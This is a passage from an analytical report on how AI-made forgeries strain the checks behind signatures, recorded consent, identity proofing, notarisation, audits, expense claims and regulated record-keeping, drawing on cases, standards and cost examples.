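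Eight examiners made 61 of the 114 false matches. Examiners who lacked two years of supervised training, or who had testified before finishing it, gave firm answers more often and were wrong more often. Examiners also rated most of their false matches as easy comparisons, so an examiner's confidence is a poor guide to her accuracy. Her results on a test like this one would be a better guide.

The study measures how often examiners confuse two people's natural writing. It did not test forgery, since it included no signatures and the writers were not trying to copy anyone. In *Signature Authentication by Forensic Document Examiners* (2001), Kam and colleagues found that examiners accepted about 0.5% of forged signatures as genuine and rejected about 7% of genuine ones. A clerk at a counter is usually a lay person, and lay people in the study accepted 6.5% of the forgeries and rejected 26% of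 the genuine signatures.

A scan hides pen pressure and other details that an examiner would look for on paper. It also lets a landlord cut a tenant's signature out of a scanned lease and paste it under any promise. An examiner who compared the handwriting would correctly conclude that the tenant wrote the signature. An ink signature on paper would also show that the tenant had the page in front of him, but with a scan he may never have seen it. Using the same image twice could expose the landlord, since two identical signatures cannot both be original, but the landlord can easily avoid this.

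Comparing signatures still works fairly well for ink on paper, provided that the supposed signer learns of the signature and can pay an examiner. A scanned signature that arrives alone fails the test in the first section, because the person offering it can produce it without anyone else's help. It is more useful when it comes with something harder to fake, such as an email from the tenant's own account.

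### Recorded consent

After a recorded call confirming a sale, RPA Energy, which sold electricity and gas in Ohio, put the customer's initials or signature on the contract electronically and posted a copy. The Supreme Court of Ohio's *In re RPA Energy, Inc* (2026) notes that several customers testified that they had never agreed to this. The signature was therefore no better evidence of a customer's agreement than the recording.

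Ohio requires an independent company to call anyone who signs up for energy on the doorstep, confirm that they want to switch, and record the call. When the state regulator asked the energy supplier RPA for these recordings, it received some false ones. In one, another person's voice had replaced the customer's. RPA blamed its vendors, who earned a commission on each enrolment. A court upheld the regulator's decision to take away RPA's licences, but sent a $1.44 million penalty back to the regulator because it had not properly explained the amount.

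Other Ohio suppliers have faced similar findings or allegations. *Connecticut-based company barred from operating in Ohio after PUCO investigation* (WOSU, 2024) reports that investigators caught Realgy Energy because several customers' voices appeared in the same sales call. WOSU (2025) reported that the regulator's staff later accused SunSea Energy of altering its quality control recordings.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, dealt with the same kind of fraud in long-distance service. Companies were switching customers without permission, which is known as slamming. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2015) describes more than 150 complaints against the company GPSPS. When customers objected, GPSPS told them it had a recording of someone in the household agreeing. In one recording, the speaker gave the name of a customer's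 husband, who had been dead for seven years.

FCC staff asked ten complainants to listen to the recordings, and all ten said the voice was not theirs or that of anyone in their household. The recordings gave wrong birth dates or maiden names, and some were in Spanish although the customer did not speak Spanish on the phone. The final fine was $9.065 million, according to TelecomTV's *FCC Fines GPSPS $9.065 Million for Illegally Billing Customers*.

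A voice clone would remove most of these clues. A forger could copy the customer's voice from a short sales call and find the right birth date in stolen data. The customer would still deny agreeing, but so would a customer who had agreed and then changed their mind.

The customer's phone company could settle many of these disputes, because its log shows whether the verifier ever called. Checking the log would have exposed recordings of calls that never took place, and nobody would have had to judge a voice. It would not expose a forger who made a real call, kept the customer talking for a minute and then replaced the audio.

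It also matters who makes the recording and how they are paid. RPA's vendors had a reason to cheat on every call. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2021) fined another company, Tele Circuit, $4.145 million for switching and charging people without permission, but dropped a charge of submitting false recordings. Tele Circuit had shown that its verifier was independent, that Tele Circuit could not alter the recordings, and that the verifier's pay did not depend on how many customers said yes. The FCC was still concerned about whether the recordings were authentic, but concluded that the company had a reasonable basis for trusting them.

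The rules currently let a phone company prove a customer's consent to a change of carrier with a signed letter, a recorded conversation with an independent verifier, a state-approved method for service within that state, or a call from the customer to a toll-free number that logs the line. The FCC's *Protecting Consumers from Unauthorized Carrier Changes and Related Unauthorized Charges* (2025) proposes to replace this list with a looser duty to follow procedures "reasonably designed" to verify consent. In a dispute, the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it had followed those procedures and had not misled the customer.

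The FCC's main reason is that slamming has nearly disappeared, partly because few people now buy long-distance service separately. It processed 20,475 slamming complaints in 1997, but as of July 2025 it had received none that year describing a slam. The rules do not cover internet phone services and generally exclude mobile companies. NCLC (2025), a consumer law group, asked for stronger checks against "manufactured consent".

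Relaxing rules against a fraud that hardly exists is reasonable, but two parts of the proposal look unwise. The new standard of proof concerns the company's procedures, so a company could meet it with a recording it made itself. The FCC would also stop requiring companies to let customers "freeze" their choice of provider, although customers could still ask for a freeze. A freeze is the best protection against a false recording because the customer has to lift it with the existing provider, and a recording made by the new provider is not enough.

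### A familiar voice or face on a call

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer, asking for a secret payment. The employee suspected fraud, but then joined a video call in which the chief financial officer and several colleagues were all deepfakes. The employee made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

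The employee's first reaction was right. The same people had arranged both the message and the call, so the call was not the independent check it seemed to be. A call to the finance chief's usual number would have been independent.

The FBI first reported losses from AI-related scams for 2025. It counted 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, or about $40,000 per complaint, out of nearly $21 billion lost to all online crime, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Older adults lost $352 million of the $893 million, AARP reports.

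These figures are poor evidence of how often a fake voice or face defeats a check. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the total came from investment scams, in which the fraudster often uses AI to make an offer look attractive rather than to impersonate someone the victim knows. The rest, about $261 million, covers many kinds of scam, including calls that use a cloned voice to impersonate a relative in trouble. The FBI also thinks the total may be too low, because victims who do not realise that a voice was synthetic will not mention AI.

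Clones fooled listeners so often in the experiment described earlier that recognising a voice is no longer a good reason to send money. Calling back on a number already on file is a much better check, because the forger would have to take over the real person's phone or change the number in the company's records beforehand.

Calling back to check a payment request is also cheap. In an invented example, one in 2,000 requests to pay a new account is fraudulent and the average payment is $100,000, so the expected loss is $50 per request. A ten-minute call that costs $10 and stops nine frauds in ten would prevent $45 of that loss, and it would still be worth making if fraud were four times rarer. The rule has to apply to everyone, since fraudsters often pose as a boss in a hurry. A parent who thinks a child is in jail will find it harder to hang up and check, especially if the caller says the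 child's phone is broken.

Some countries have moved the cost of such frauds to the banks. Since October 2024, British banks have generally had to reimburse consumers whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. This gives banks a reason to delay and question suspicious payments. The scheme would not have helped Arup, because it does not cover large companies or payments from Hong Kong.

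### An identity document and a selfie

An online bank often asks a new customer for a photograph of a driving licence and a selfie, and software examines the licence and compares the two faces. In the United States, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set the standard for such checks on federal agencies' websites, and many private companies also follow them. The organisation doing the check works out which person the applicant claims to be, confirms that the documents and details are genuine, and then confirms that the applicant is that person.

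An applicant can cheat in three main ways. He can submit a forged document, which image generators have made easier to produce. He can hold a photograph, mask or screen in front of the camera. Or he can use an injection attack, which feeds false video straight into the software in place of the camera's picture. Many systems look for signs of life, such as blinking or turning the head, but an injected deepfake can blink on request. Biometric Update's *AI deepfakes push biometric industry toward measurable assurance* quotes a specialist, Chris Allgrove, as saying that proving a user is alive "isn't really enough anymore".

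A match between the selfie and the licence doesn't by itself establish the applicant's identity, because the applicant supplies both. A forger can print the victim's real name, licence number and birth date next to his own face. If the bank checks only the written details against official records, they match, and the selfie matches the licence. The bank needs a photograph that the forger did not supply, either from the licensing authority or from a passport chip, which holds a copy digitally signed by the issuing country. NIST's top grade of identity evidence, "superior", must contain data that the issuer has digitally signed.

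NIST sets three levels of checking for different risks.

| Level | What it requires | What NIST designed it to resist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A check of the main details against an authoritative or credible source | Automated mass applications and invented identities |
| 2 | More evidence, and stricter checks that it belongs to the applicant | Targeted attacks, stolen documents and basic forgeries |
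| 3 | An on-site session with a trained agent, who collects a fingerprint, face image or other biometric | Advanced forgeries and more skilful deception |

The organisation can carry out the first two levels remotely. At the third level, the agent may still appear on a screen, but the applicant must use a device that the organisation controls at a place it has chosen. That defeats most injection attacks, because the forger cannot easily access the software that runs the organisation's camera.

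NIST addresses the attacks that AI makes easier, such as forged documents and faked media, rather than treating AI as a separate threat. This seems sensible, because a bank needs to know that a licence is false, whatever tool made it. The 2025 edition of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* added controls for injection attacks and forged media. iProov (2025), a company that sells face checks, reads the guidelines' second level as requiring organisations that check people remotely without an agent to look for masks and screens and to analyse the media for signs of AI generation. Such detection has the same weaknesses as the detectors discussed earlier.

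Easy forgery also lets fraudsters make many attempts. If a remote check stops 99% of false applications, a program that submits 1,000 of them still opens 10 accounts. A forger who has to appear in person can't make 1,000 attempts, and the organisation's camera records his face each time he tries.

Under the NIST process, after accepting an applicant, the organisation also sends a notice to an address it has confirmed. The victim may learn of the fraud within days if the address comes from an official record, but the notice goes to the forger if he supplied his own address or phone number and got it confirmed.

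### Signatures that a supervised provider stands behind

The EU's eIDAS regulation lets people pass a strict identity check once and rely on it afterwards. A typed name, a scanned signature and a cryptographic signature can all count as electronic signatures, and a court cannot reject one just because it is electronic. But only a qualified electronic signature automatically has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. To make one, the signer needs a certificate from a qualified provider and a certified device to hold the secret key, which may be at the provider's premises.

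When a company uses a qualified seal, courts presume that the sealed data are unchanged and come from that company. The presumption for qualified time-stamps also covers the integrity of the data.

To qualify for this treatment, the provider must check the customer's identity before issuing the certificate, undergo an audit at least every two years, and submit to supervision by a national authority that can take away its qualified status. If the provider breaks the rules and someone loses money, the law presumes the provider was at fault unless the provider proves otherwise. The coalition behind C2PA has adopted much weaker versions of these safeguards.

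French law requires a judge to inquire when a party denies a handwritten signature, but it presumes that a qualified electronic signature is reliable. Someone who denies a qualified signature has to give the judge a reason to set the presumption aside. This is fair if the provider that issued the certificate checked who the signer was, but it is hard on someone who has never heard of the provider and learns of the certificate when a lender sues him.

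The weak point is enrolment, when the provider checks the applicant's identity. If a forger persuades the provider that he is the tenant, he receives a real certificate in the tenant's name, and any contract he signs with it will pass every technical check. In 2022 the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, showed that it could defeat several video identification services with open-source software and a little red watercolour paint. By defeating one of them, it got into a volunteer's electronic health record, and the agency responsible for Germany's digital health system then barred health insurers from using video identification. German providers also used video identification to issue qualified certificates.

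Under a 2024 amendment to eIDAS, a provider may identify a customer in several ways, including in person, through a secure electronic identity such as the new EU digital wallet, or by another method if an auditor confirms that it gives a high level of confidence. The audit should include attempts to fool the system with current deepfakes, repeated every few months, because a system that passed two years ago may not detect fakes from today's generators.

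The presumption is reliable against an impostor who has only the tenant's signature or voice, because the impostor would also have to deceive a supervised company with money at stake. It is less reliable if people can enrol by video, and it offers little protection against a relative who picks up the tenant's phone and knows the PIN. The law could reduce the damage by requiring providers to write to the person's officially registered address whenever they issue a certificate, much as some American counties alert owners to new deeds.

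### Notarisation by video

In an acknowledgment, the usual notarial form for American deeds, the notary certifies that a person appeared before her on a given date, that she identified that person, and that the person acknowledged signing. A notary does not vouch for a document's contents, so she does not certify that the signer owns the land.

More than 40 states now allow a signer to appear before a notary by video. Typically, software checks the signer's identity document, the signer answers questions drawn from personal and financial records, and the system records the session. A forger with stolen data may know the answers, and a well-made fake can deceive an honest notary because she sees only what the software shows her.

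But video also leaves better evidence than a stamp does. Shaneika Seymore notarised a deed whose supposed signers had both died. If the law had required a recording, someone would have had to impersonate the dead owners on camera, and investigators could have watched it. A recording helps most if a separate company stores it, so that a dishonest notary cannot delete it.

The states' rules differ, and Congress has been considering a common minimum for years. NAHB's *House Approves Remote Notary Bill* (2023) reported that the House passed a version of the SECURE Notarization Act in February 2023. The sponsors reintroduced the bill in 2025. A mortgage industry official quoted by Senator Warner's office (2025) said it would set federal minimum standards so that notaries in every state could work online. The bill had not moved beyond committee by June 2026, according to LegiScan's *US SB1561*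 (2025).

The bill would require identity checks and recordings kept for at least five years, according to PolicyRisk, a service that tracks legislation. Missing a step would not by itself make a notarisation void, which protects buyers who could not have known about the mistake but gives notaries less reason to be careful. The notary's signature and title would also serve as proof that they are genuine, an assumption Lisa Findley exploited when she forged a notary's signature on the Graceland papers.

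Some states are trying to make notaries easier to check. A Utah bill, *Notary Amendments* (2026), would require newly commissioned notaries to keep a journal of their work. A recorder could then ask whether a particular deed appears in it.

The Arizona Senate passed a bill in February 2026 that would require county recorders to check a notary's status before recording a quitclaim deed, according to PRIA (2026), an association for the land records industry. A House committee then backed an amendment to replace the whole text. The check in the Senate's version would catch an invented notary or one whose commission had lapsed. It would probably have missed Findley, who used the name of a real notary from another state, and Seymore, who held a commission.

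Five years may also be too short a time to keep the recordings. An owner of vacant land who gets no alert may not look at the title until she tries to sell, and by then the company may have deleted the video of the person who posed as her.

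## Auditing accounts and paying claims on documents

A company's auditor can ask to see almost anything, but most of what she sees comes from the company she is checking. She tests samples of invoices, bank statements and contracts, then gives an opinion on whether the accounts contain errors large enough to mislead investors and lenders. Employers, insurers and restaurants make a similar judgement, much faster, when they pay a claim based on a receipt or a photograph.

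### When an auditor may treat a document as genuine

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which auditors in many countries follow. ISA 200 covers the general aims of an audit, and its guidance lets an auditor "accept records and documents as genuine" unless she has reason to believe otherwise. The same sentence is in the current version of ISA 240, the fraud standard, but not in a revised version.

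The board deleted the sentence to encourage scepticism, according to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025), a staff paper on the revision. Accounting firms and professional bodies generally worried that the deletion would seem to make auditors responsible for authenticating documents. Regulators generally thought the board should also delete the sentence from ISA 200, but the board left that decision to a separate project.

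This argument overstates the effect of the deletion. Under the IAASB's *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), the revised ISA 240, an auditor must investigate if something makes her believe that a document may not be authentic. She does not have to carry out procedures designed to find forgeries, so she can still accept an invoice that looks ordinary. The revised standard applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. For a company whose year starts in January, the first audit under it will cover the 2027 accounts, which most auditors will sign in 2028.

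The guidance lists signs that might make an auditor suspicious. Some of them no longer tell her much.

| Warning sign in the revised ISA 240 | How well it works against a forger with AI |
|---|---|
| An unexpected logo, address, font or layout | Poorly, if the forger has one genuine invoice to copy |
| Missing information that normally appears | Poorly, for the same reason |
| A file edited after its supposed completion | Poorly, because ordinary software can change the date |
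| Serial numbers that repeat or are out of order | Fairly well, if the auditor has other invoices from that supplier |
| Prices or terms that make no commercial sense | Fairly well, though an insider knows what would look normal |

The last two work better because the auditor compares the document with something else she knows. The guidance suggests that a suspicious auditor could ask managers, confirm the document with the third party, hire an expert or use software that tests authenticity. Asking managers is the weakest option because they may have forged the document.

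The Public Interest Oversight Board, which supervises the IAASB's work, noted that auditors' failures over falsified documents in some major scandals had led people to expect audits to include some check for such documents (PIOB, 2026). In August 2026, the IAASB published drafts of three more revised standards (IAASB, 2026). *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (AUASB, 2026), a consultation paper from Australia's auditing standards board, explains that the drafts would delete the sentence from ISA 200 too. Auditors would have to evaluate whether information is reliable, rather than only consider it as they do now, and authenticity would be one of the attributes they might look at. They still would not have to consider the authenticity of every document, which seems right because authenticating thousands of routine invoices would cost a great deal and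 find very little.

Another proposal in the same drafts would remove the duty to test every material balance and type of transaction directly. Where the risk is not high, auditors could rely entirely on testing the company's controls. Fewer people might then look at the documents, but this could be an improvement if the controls are good. A company that pays an invoice only when it matches an order from one department and a delivery note from another is harder to deceive than an auditor who looks at the invoice alone, though the matching does not help if one manager can produce all three documents.

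Comments on the drafts close on 15 December 2026, and IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives late 2027 as the target for final standards. These would take effect at least 18 months later, so for a company whose financial year starts in January, they might not apply before the audit of its 2030 accounts.

Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow different standards, set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Its *AS 1105*, on audit evidence, states that an auditor "is not expected to be an expert in document authentication". If conditions indicate that a document may not be authentic, she should change her procedures or add to them. It is reasonable not to expect forensic expertise, but this rule, like the international one, requires extra work only when something looks wrong.

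The auditor, unlike Tennessee's register of deeds, has the means and the right to check documents. But the investors who would lose money from a forgery never see the documents, so they cannot object. Accepting documents by default therefore becomes less reliable as forgery gets easier, and it fails when the only support for a large balance is a document the company supplied.

### Which evidence counts for more

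AS 1105 also ranks evidence by reliability. In general, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained through someone else. Both principles still work very well when forgery is easy, because they concern who controls the source.

The standard also ranks original documents above photocopies and scans. This made sense when suppliers posted invoices on headed paper, but most now email a PDF. Asking for the original still helps an auditor check a signed paper contract, but it helps very little with an electronic invoice, because a fabricated file also has an original.

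A newer paragraph, .10A, covers electronic files that a company received from outsiders and gives to its auditor. The auditor must understand where the company got the files and how it handled them, and must test either whether the company changed them or the controls that should prevent changes. According to PCAOB (2025), the paragraph applies to fiscal years that begin on or after 15 December 2025, so auditors are applying it for the first time to most companies' 2026 accounts.

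Suppose a manager changes a supplier's invoice from $4,000 to $40,000 to hide a theft. If the auditor compares the file with the copy in the company's incoming mail, she will find the change. But if the manager has set up a fake supplier that emails an invoice for $40,000, the two copies will match. Paragraph .10A is mostly a test of whether a document has been altered, though an auditor who takes seriously the duty to understand the source may ask who the supplier is.

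### Asking the bank

The most reliable ordinary check is a confirmation, in which the auditor writes to a bank or customer and asks what it holds or owes. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, which applies to fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025, the auditor chooses the items, sends the requests herself and receives the replies directly. She can instead read the records in the bank's own system. The requirement for cash is new, according to the adopting notice in the Federal Register (2023), but auditors already normally had to confirm customers' debts.

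Russell Wasendorf, owner of the Iowa futures broker Peregrine Financial Group, stole customers' money for nearly 20 years and got round bank confirmations by answering them himself. He admitted making false bank statements with Photoshop, Excel, scanners and ordinary printers. Auditors and regulators also wrote to the bank to check balances, so he set up a post office box and passed it off as the bank's address. When a request arrived, he typed in the balance he needed, forged a bank officer's signature and posted the form back.

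Wasendorf was caught in July 2012, when the industry's regulator began getting account balances electronically from the banks. Peregrine had claimed to hold roughly $225 million at one bank, but the account contained about $5 million. A court sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

Wasendorf forged his statements without AI, and they might look no better if he made them today. The auditor's letter was supposed to reach a source he did not control, but it went to his post office box. AS 2310 lists signs that someone has intercepted a request, such as a reply from an address other than the one on the request. Wasendorf's replies would have passed this check because the request already carried his address. The standard also has the auditor check that requests are properly addressed, which works only if she gets the address from somewhere other than the company. Calling a finance chief back on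 a known number is the same precaution.

Many auditors now send requests through an electronic service that connects them with banks. The standard forbids using such a service if the company being audited could override the service's protections against interception. The rule matters more now that software can forge a bank officer's reply and answer follow-up questions in the same style.

Confirming what customers owe is harder, because customers have no duty to reply and little reason to bother. If an auditor's experience shows that confirmation is not feasible, she can use other evidence, including purchase orders and shipping papers that the company received from outsiders, but these documents have become easier to fabricate. She would do better to start by checking the bank's records to see whether the customer later paid. Even a recorded payment is not conclusive, because a fraudster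 can send the company's own money out and back again to look like a sale.

Other audit standard setters are making similar changes. In the United States, the American Institute of CPAs' standards board has approved a requirement to confirm cash held by third parties unless certain conditions exist (Bramwell, *AICPA's Auditing Board Updates Confirmation Standards*). In September, the IAASB (2026) discussed the first full draft of its revised confirmation standard, ISA 505, which it hopes to finish in early 2028.

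### Receipts, invoices and damage photographs

Forged receipts matter to the employer who reimburses them but rarely to the auditor of a large company, because even hundreds of them are too small to make the accounts misleading. Employees used to make false receipts with templates from websites, but AI is now the most common method, according to *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (Gaetano, 2026). Some of this change is probably the same people switching to a better tool, so it does not show how much expense fraud has grown.

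Most of the other figures come from companies that sell software for handling expenses or invoices, and they gain when customers worry about fraud.

| Who produced the figure | What they reported | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Emburse, which sells expense software | 29% of UK employees admitted using AI to make or alter receipts | How many receipts each person faked |
| AppZen, which sells software that checks expenses | AI made about 14% of the fraudulent documents it found in September 2025, and none a year earlier | The fakes it did not find |
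| Yooz, which sells invoice software | Of 750 US finance staff, 70% either knew that someone had tried payment fraud on their employer within two years or were unsure | How many knew of an attempt, and whether AI was involved |

The first figure comes from Emburse's press release *Over a Quarter of UK Employees Admit to Using AI to Generate* (2026), and the last from Lagonsin's *AI fraud fears rise as payment scams hit finance teams* (2026). O'Bannon's *Report Suggests 40% of Workers Have Used AI to Make Fake Expense* (2026) covers a report with an even higher figure and adds that some employees used AI tools their employer had paid for.

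Even if 29% is right, it does not mean that 29% of receipts are false. Suppose 1,000 employees each claim 20 receipts a year. If 290 of them each fake one, about 1.5% of the 20,000 receipts are false. If they each fake five, the share is about 7%. An employer would have to check some receipts to find out which is closer.

Photographs of damage have a similar problem. British restaurants are facing more fake complaints from customers who send AI-generated images to get refunds or free meals, according to *AI Food Fraud* (Clark, 2026). A photograph of a spoiled meal was never strong evidence, because the restaurant knows only what left its kitchen and the customer could put a hair in the food. But a customer who did that usually had to give up at least part of the meal, and now he can eat it all and send a generated picture.

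Insurers saw altered images before image generators were good. In 2024 the British arm of the insurer Allianz reported a 300% rise in cases involving altered images, videos and documents between 2021-22 and 2022-23. That figure does not show how many claims were false, and some of the rise may be due to insurers looking harder. There seems to be no good estimate of how often insurers pay for damage that exists only in a computer-generated image.

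Paying a claim on a photograph alone fails the test in the first section, though an insurer or restaurant may reasonably accept small losses to save the cost of checking. Those losses were smaller when a false claim took more effort.

### Testing 60 receipts

Suppose an employer's internal auditor picks 60 receipts at random from 10,000, of which 200 (2%) are forged. Each receipt she picks has a 98% chance of being genuine, so the chance that all 60 are genuine is 0.98 to the power of 60, or about 30%. If she recognises every forgery she sees, she therefore has about a 70% chance of finding at least one.

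If the forgeries are good and she recognises only one in five, each receipt has a 0.4% chance of exposing a forgery. With the same sample size and number of forgeries as before, her chance of finding at least one falls to 21%.

| How she checks the 60 receipts | Share of sampled forgeries she recognises | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| By eye, when forgeries are crude | All | 70% |
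| By eye, when forgeries are good | One in five | 21% |
| By asking the issuers, half of whom reply, and by eye for the rest | Three in five | 52% |
| By asking the issuers, all of whom reply | All | 70% |

Asking the shop, hotel or taxi company that supposedly issued each receipt brings the chance back to 70%, if they all reply and their records are right. The auditor needs to look up the issuer's phone number herself, since a forger can print his own on the receipt.

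She could also get back to 70% by testing more receipts by eye, but she would need about 300, five times as many. At five minutes each, that would take 25 hours, while looking at 60 receipts and spending another 15 minutes confirming each one takes 20. The gap widens as forgeries improve. If she recognised only one forgery in 100, she would need to look at about 6,000 of the 10,000 receipts. This illustrates the reasoning behind AS 1105's rule that more of the same evidence cannot make up for its poor quality.

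Good forgeries also make a clean result less reassuring. If an auditor finds nothing wrong in 60 receipts and would have recognised any forgery, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all the receipts are forged. If she would have recognised only one forgery in five, that limit rises to about 24%. An auditor who has not measured how many forgeries she misses does not know which limit applies. Her employer could measure this cheaply by mixing fake receipts into her samples. It would be sensible to test detection software the same way.

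### Four repairs and what they cost

Confirmation works best with banks, which keep good records and answer auditors routinely, and works badly for small purchases such as lunch at a café. AS 2310 notes that leaving the amount blank for the bank or customer to fill in may give better evidence, because they can't simply agree to a figure, but that fewer people reply. An employer could reasonably reserve confirmation for large receipts and a small random sample of the rest.

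Direct data feeds avoid the need for a reply. If employees pay with a company card, the card company sends the employer the date, amount and seller for every purchase, and the employee cannot edit the list. A forged receipt for a $90 dinner then has no matching payment. This is probably the best fix for expense fraud, and many employers already have it. It does not cover cash or personal cards, and it usually does not show what the employee bought, so an employee can still claim a $90 present for a friend as a business expense. For an auditor, reading a company's balance on the bank's own website is as reliable as a direct feed, but she has to make sure she is on the real site and not looking at a manager's screen.

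Some countries' electronic invoicing systems put a tax authority between buyer and seller. Since 2019, most Italian businesses have had to send invoices to each other through the tax agency's exchange system, which checks the format and passes them on. In Mexico, an invoice carries a unique number that anyone can look up on the tax authority's website. Poland began requiring invoices to go through a state system in 2026. An auditor in these countries can compare a company's invoices with copies that the company cannot alter, and a made-up PDF invoice has no matching entry.

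The system proves that a registered seller issued the invoice, but not that the seller delivered anything. Mexico has long struggled with companies that sell genuine invoices for work nobody did. A forger who uses one of these companies needs an accomplice with a tax registration, which is a real obstacle, much like having to recruit a notary. The burden falls most heavily on small businesses, which have to buy or learn new software. The state also gets a detailed record of who trades with whom. These systems don't cover many of the foreign suppliers and small consumer receipts that cause trouble in expense claims.

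Finally, auditors attend companies' stock counts because a warehouse is harder to fake than a stock list, and an insurer can similarly send an inspector to a few randomly chosen claims. Suppose it pays 10,000 claims a year supported by photographs, at an average of $800 each, and 300 of them are false. Inspecting 500 at $150 each costs $75,000 and catches about 15 false claims, which saves only $12,000.

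The inspections pay for themselves only if they also deter enough false claims to cut the number from 300 to about 217, a little over a quarter. This is plausible if the insurer tells customers about the inspections before they claim, and if a false claim has consequences beyond a refusal. The inspections also put 485 honest customers through a visit they did not need, so the insurer should make the visits quick and pay undisputed claims without waiting for them.

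A large insurer has reasons beyond these savings to check claims at random. If it checked a random 500 photograph claims and found 15 false, it could estimate that about 3% of all such claims are false, give or take 1.5 percentage points. It could also count how many of the 15 its detection software had flagged, which would be more informative than a vendor's survey. Nobody will send an inspector over a £12 takeaway, but the restaurant can still ask how many refunds the customer has had this year.

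## Keeping records that a regulator will inspect

Some regulators can tell a company which records to make, when to make them and how to store them, and then send someone to inspect them. The rules for drug makers and stockbrokers are among the strictest of this kind. They make it hard to alter a record after someone has entered it, but they largely rely on that person to enter accurate information.

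### A drug maker's records

Suppose an analyst at a drug factory weighs tablets from each batch and types the weights into a database. If the factory supplies the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can inspect the database. The FDA accepts electronic records in place of paper if they meet the conditions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), known as Part 11.

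The system must keep an audit trail, an automatic log of the date and time when anyone creates, changes or deletes an entry. A change must not hide the earlier value, so if an analyst types 251 milligrams and later changes it to 249, an inspector can see both. An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as review or approval. The company must check a person's identity before issuing a signature, and nobody should be able to use someone else's signature without another person's help.

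These controls work well against an analyst who wants to replace a number she has already entered, but they do little to stop her from typing 249 without weighing the tablets. The audit trail then correctly shows that she entered 249 at 10:14 on Tuesday and never changed it. Part 11 mentions checking the device that data come from, but only "as appropriate". The company also controls who can use the system, and it may itself want a false record.

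In its guidance on the scope of Part 11, the FDA acknowledged companies' complaints that a strict reading of the rule would raise costs and discourage new technology. Since 2003 the agency's policy has been not to enforce Part 11's own audit trail requirement in most cases, but companies must still meet the record-keeping duties in other drug regulations.

Inspectors often use the acronym ALCOA to sum up what they want from data. TechnoLynx's *EU GMP Annex 11* (2026), a software vendor's guide, lists the criteria as attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate, but an invented weight can satisfy the first four.

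| Principle | What it requires | The invented 249 milligrams |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The record shows who made it | The analyst logged in as herself |
| Legible | People can read it | It is a typed number |
| Contemporaneous | She recorded it when she did the work | She typed it when she should have been weighing |
| Original | It is the first recording | There is no earlier one |
| Accurate | It matches what happened | It does not, but nothing in the record shows this |

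Cetero Research tested blood samples for drug makers at a laboratory in Houston. After an employee complained of misconduct, the FDA inspected the laboratory in 2010. In July 2011, the agency announced that staff had falsified the dates and times at which they prepared samples. In about 1,900 instances between 2005 and 2009, the technicians named in the records were not in the building at the recorded times.

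Each record had a name, a date and a time, and could look fine until someone compared it with evidence of who was at work. Staff may well have prepared many of the samples at other times, but the FDA could no longer tell which results were sound, so it told drug companies to repeat or recheck studies from a period of about five years. A computer clock that technicians could not set would have prevented many of the false times, unless colleagues logged in for each other.

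### Europe's revision

The EU's equivalent of Part 11 is Annex 11 of its guide to good manufacturing practice, whose current version dates from 2011. It calls for a second person or validated software to make an additional check of critical data entered by hand. This comes closer to the moment of entry than Part 11 does. But a colleague who checks only that 249 is within the normal range, without looking at the scales, will approve an invented weight.

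Regulators published a draft revision of Annex 11 in July 2025, along with drafts of a revised chapter on documentation and a new Annex 22 on AI. GMP Compliance's *Annex 11 Draft* explains that European inspectors wrote the drafts with PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates. The Annex 11 draft would tighten the rules on audit trails and make a direct connection between an instrument and the database the preferred alternative to copying by hand. The connection is the more useful change here because the analyst would have to put something on the scales, although she could still weigh the same good tablet twenty times.

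The revision of Annex 11 does not appear to be final. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports that by April the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments but still had to review them in detail. The European Medicines Agency aims to give the European Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026, according to *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group*. No adopted version seems to have appeared by early December, so factories still work under the 2011 text.

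According to Paris, many commenters on Annex 22 opposed banning particular technologies, such as large language models, and wanted rules that depend on the risk of each use. A ban would be clumsy, but the worry behind it is reasonable, because a model that fills in a batch record from partial notes can supply a plausible weight that nobody measured, even if no one intends to cheat.

### A broker's records

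Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires American stockbrokers to keep records of their business. Brokers who kept them electronically once had to use storage that nobody could overwrite or erase. Under amendments published in the Federal Register in November 2022, they can instead use a system with an audit trail, according to the SEC's guide to the amended rule. A broker can correct a record in such a system, but the system must keep enough information to re-create the original.

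*SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022), a note by the law firm WilmerHale, explains that the audit trail covers only the final records that brokers must keep. For example, it covers the daily list of purchases and sales but not each update to the list during the day.

Either kind of storage will preserve a made-up purchase as faithfully as a real one, but it can still help inspectors who check when the broker stored each record. Bernard Madoff, whose New York firm ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, had staff invent backdated trades for clients, using past published prices to produce steady profits. According to testimony at his employees' trial, staff once cooled a freshly printed ledger in a refrigerator and tossed it around so that auditors would think it was old.

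Storage that reliably dated each record would have stopped Madoff from choosing February's trades in March, but he could still have waited until the market closed each day and invented purchases at that day's low prices. His staff needed programs and a lot of clerical work to keep thousands of accounts consistent, and software can now do much more of that work.

### When software writes the first version

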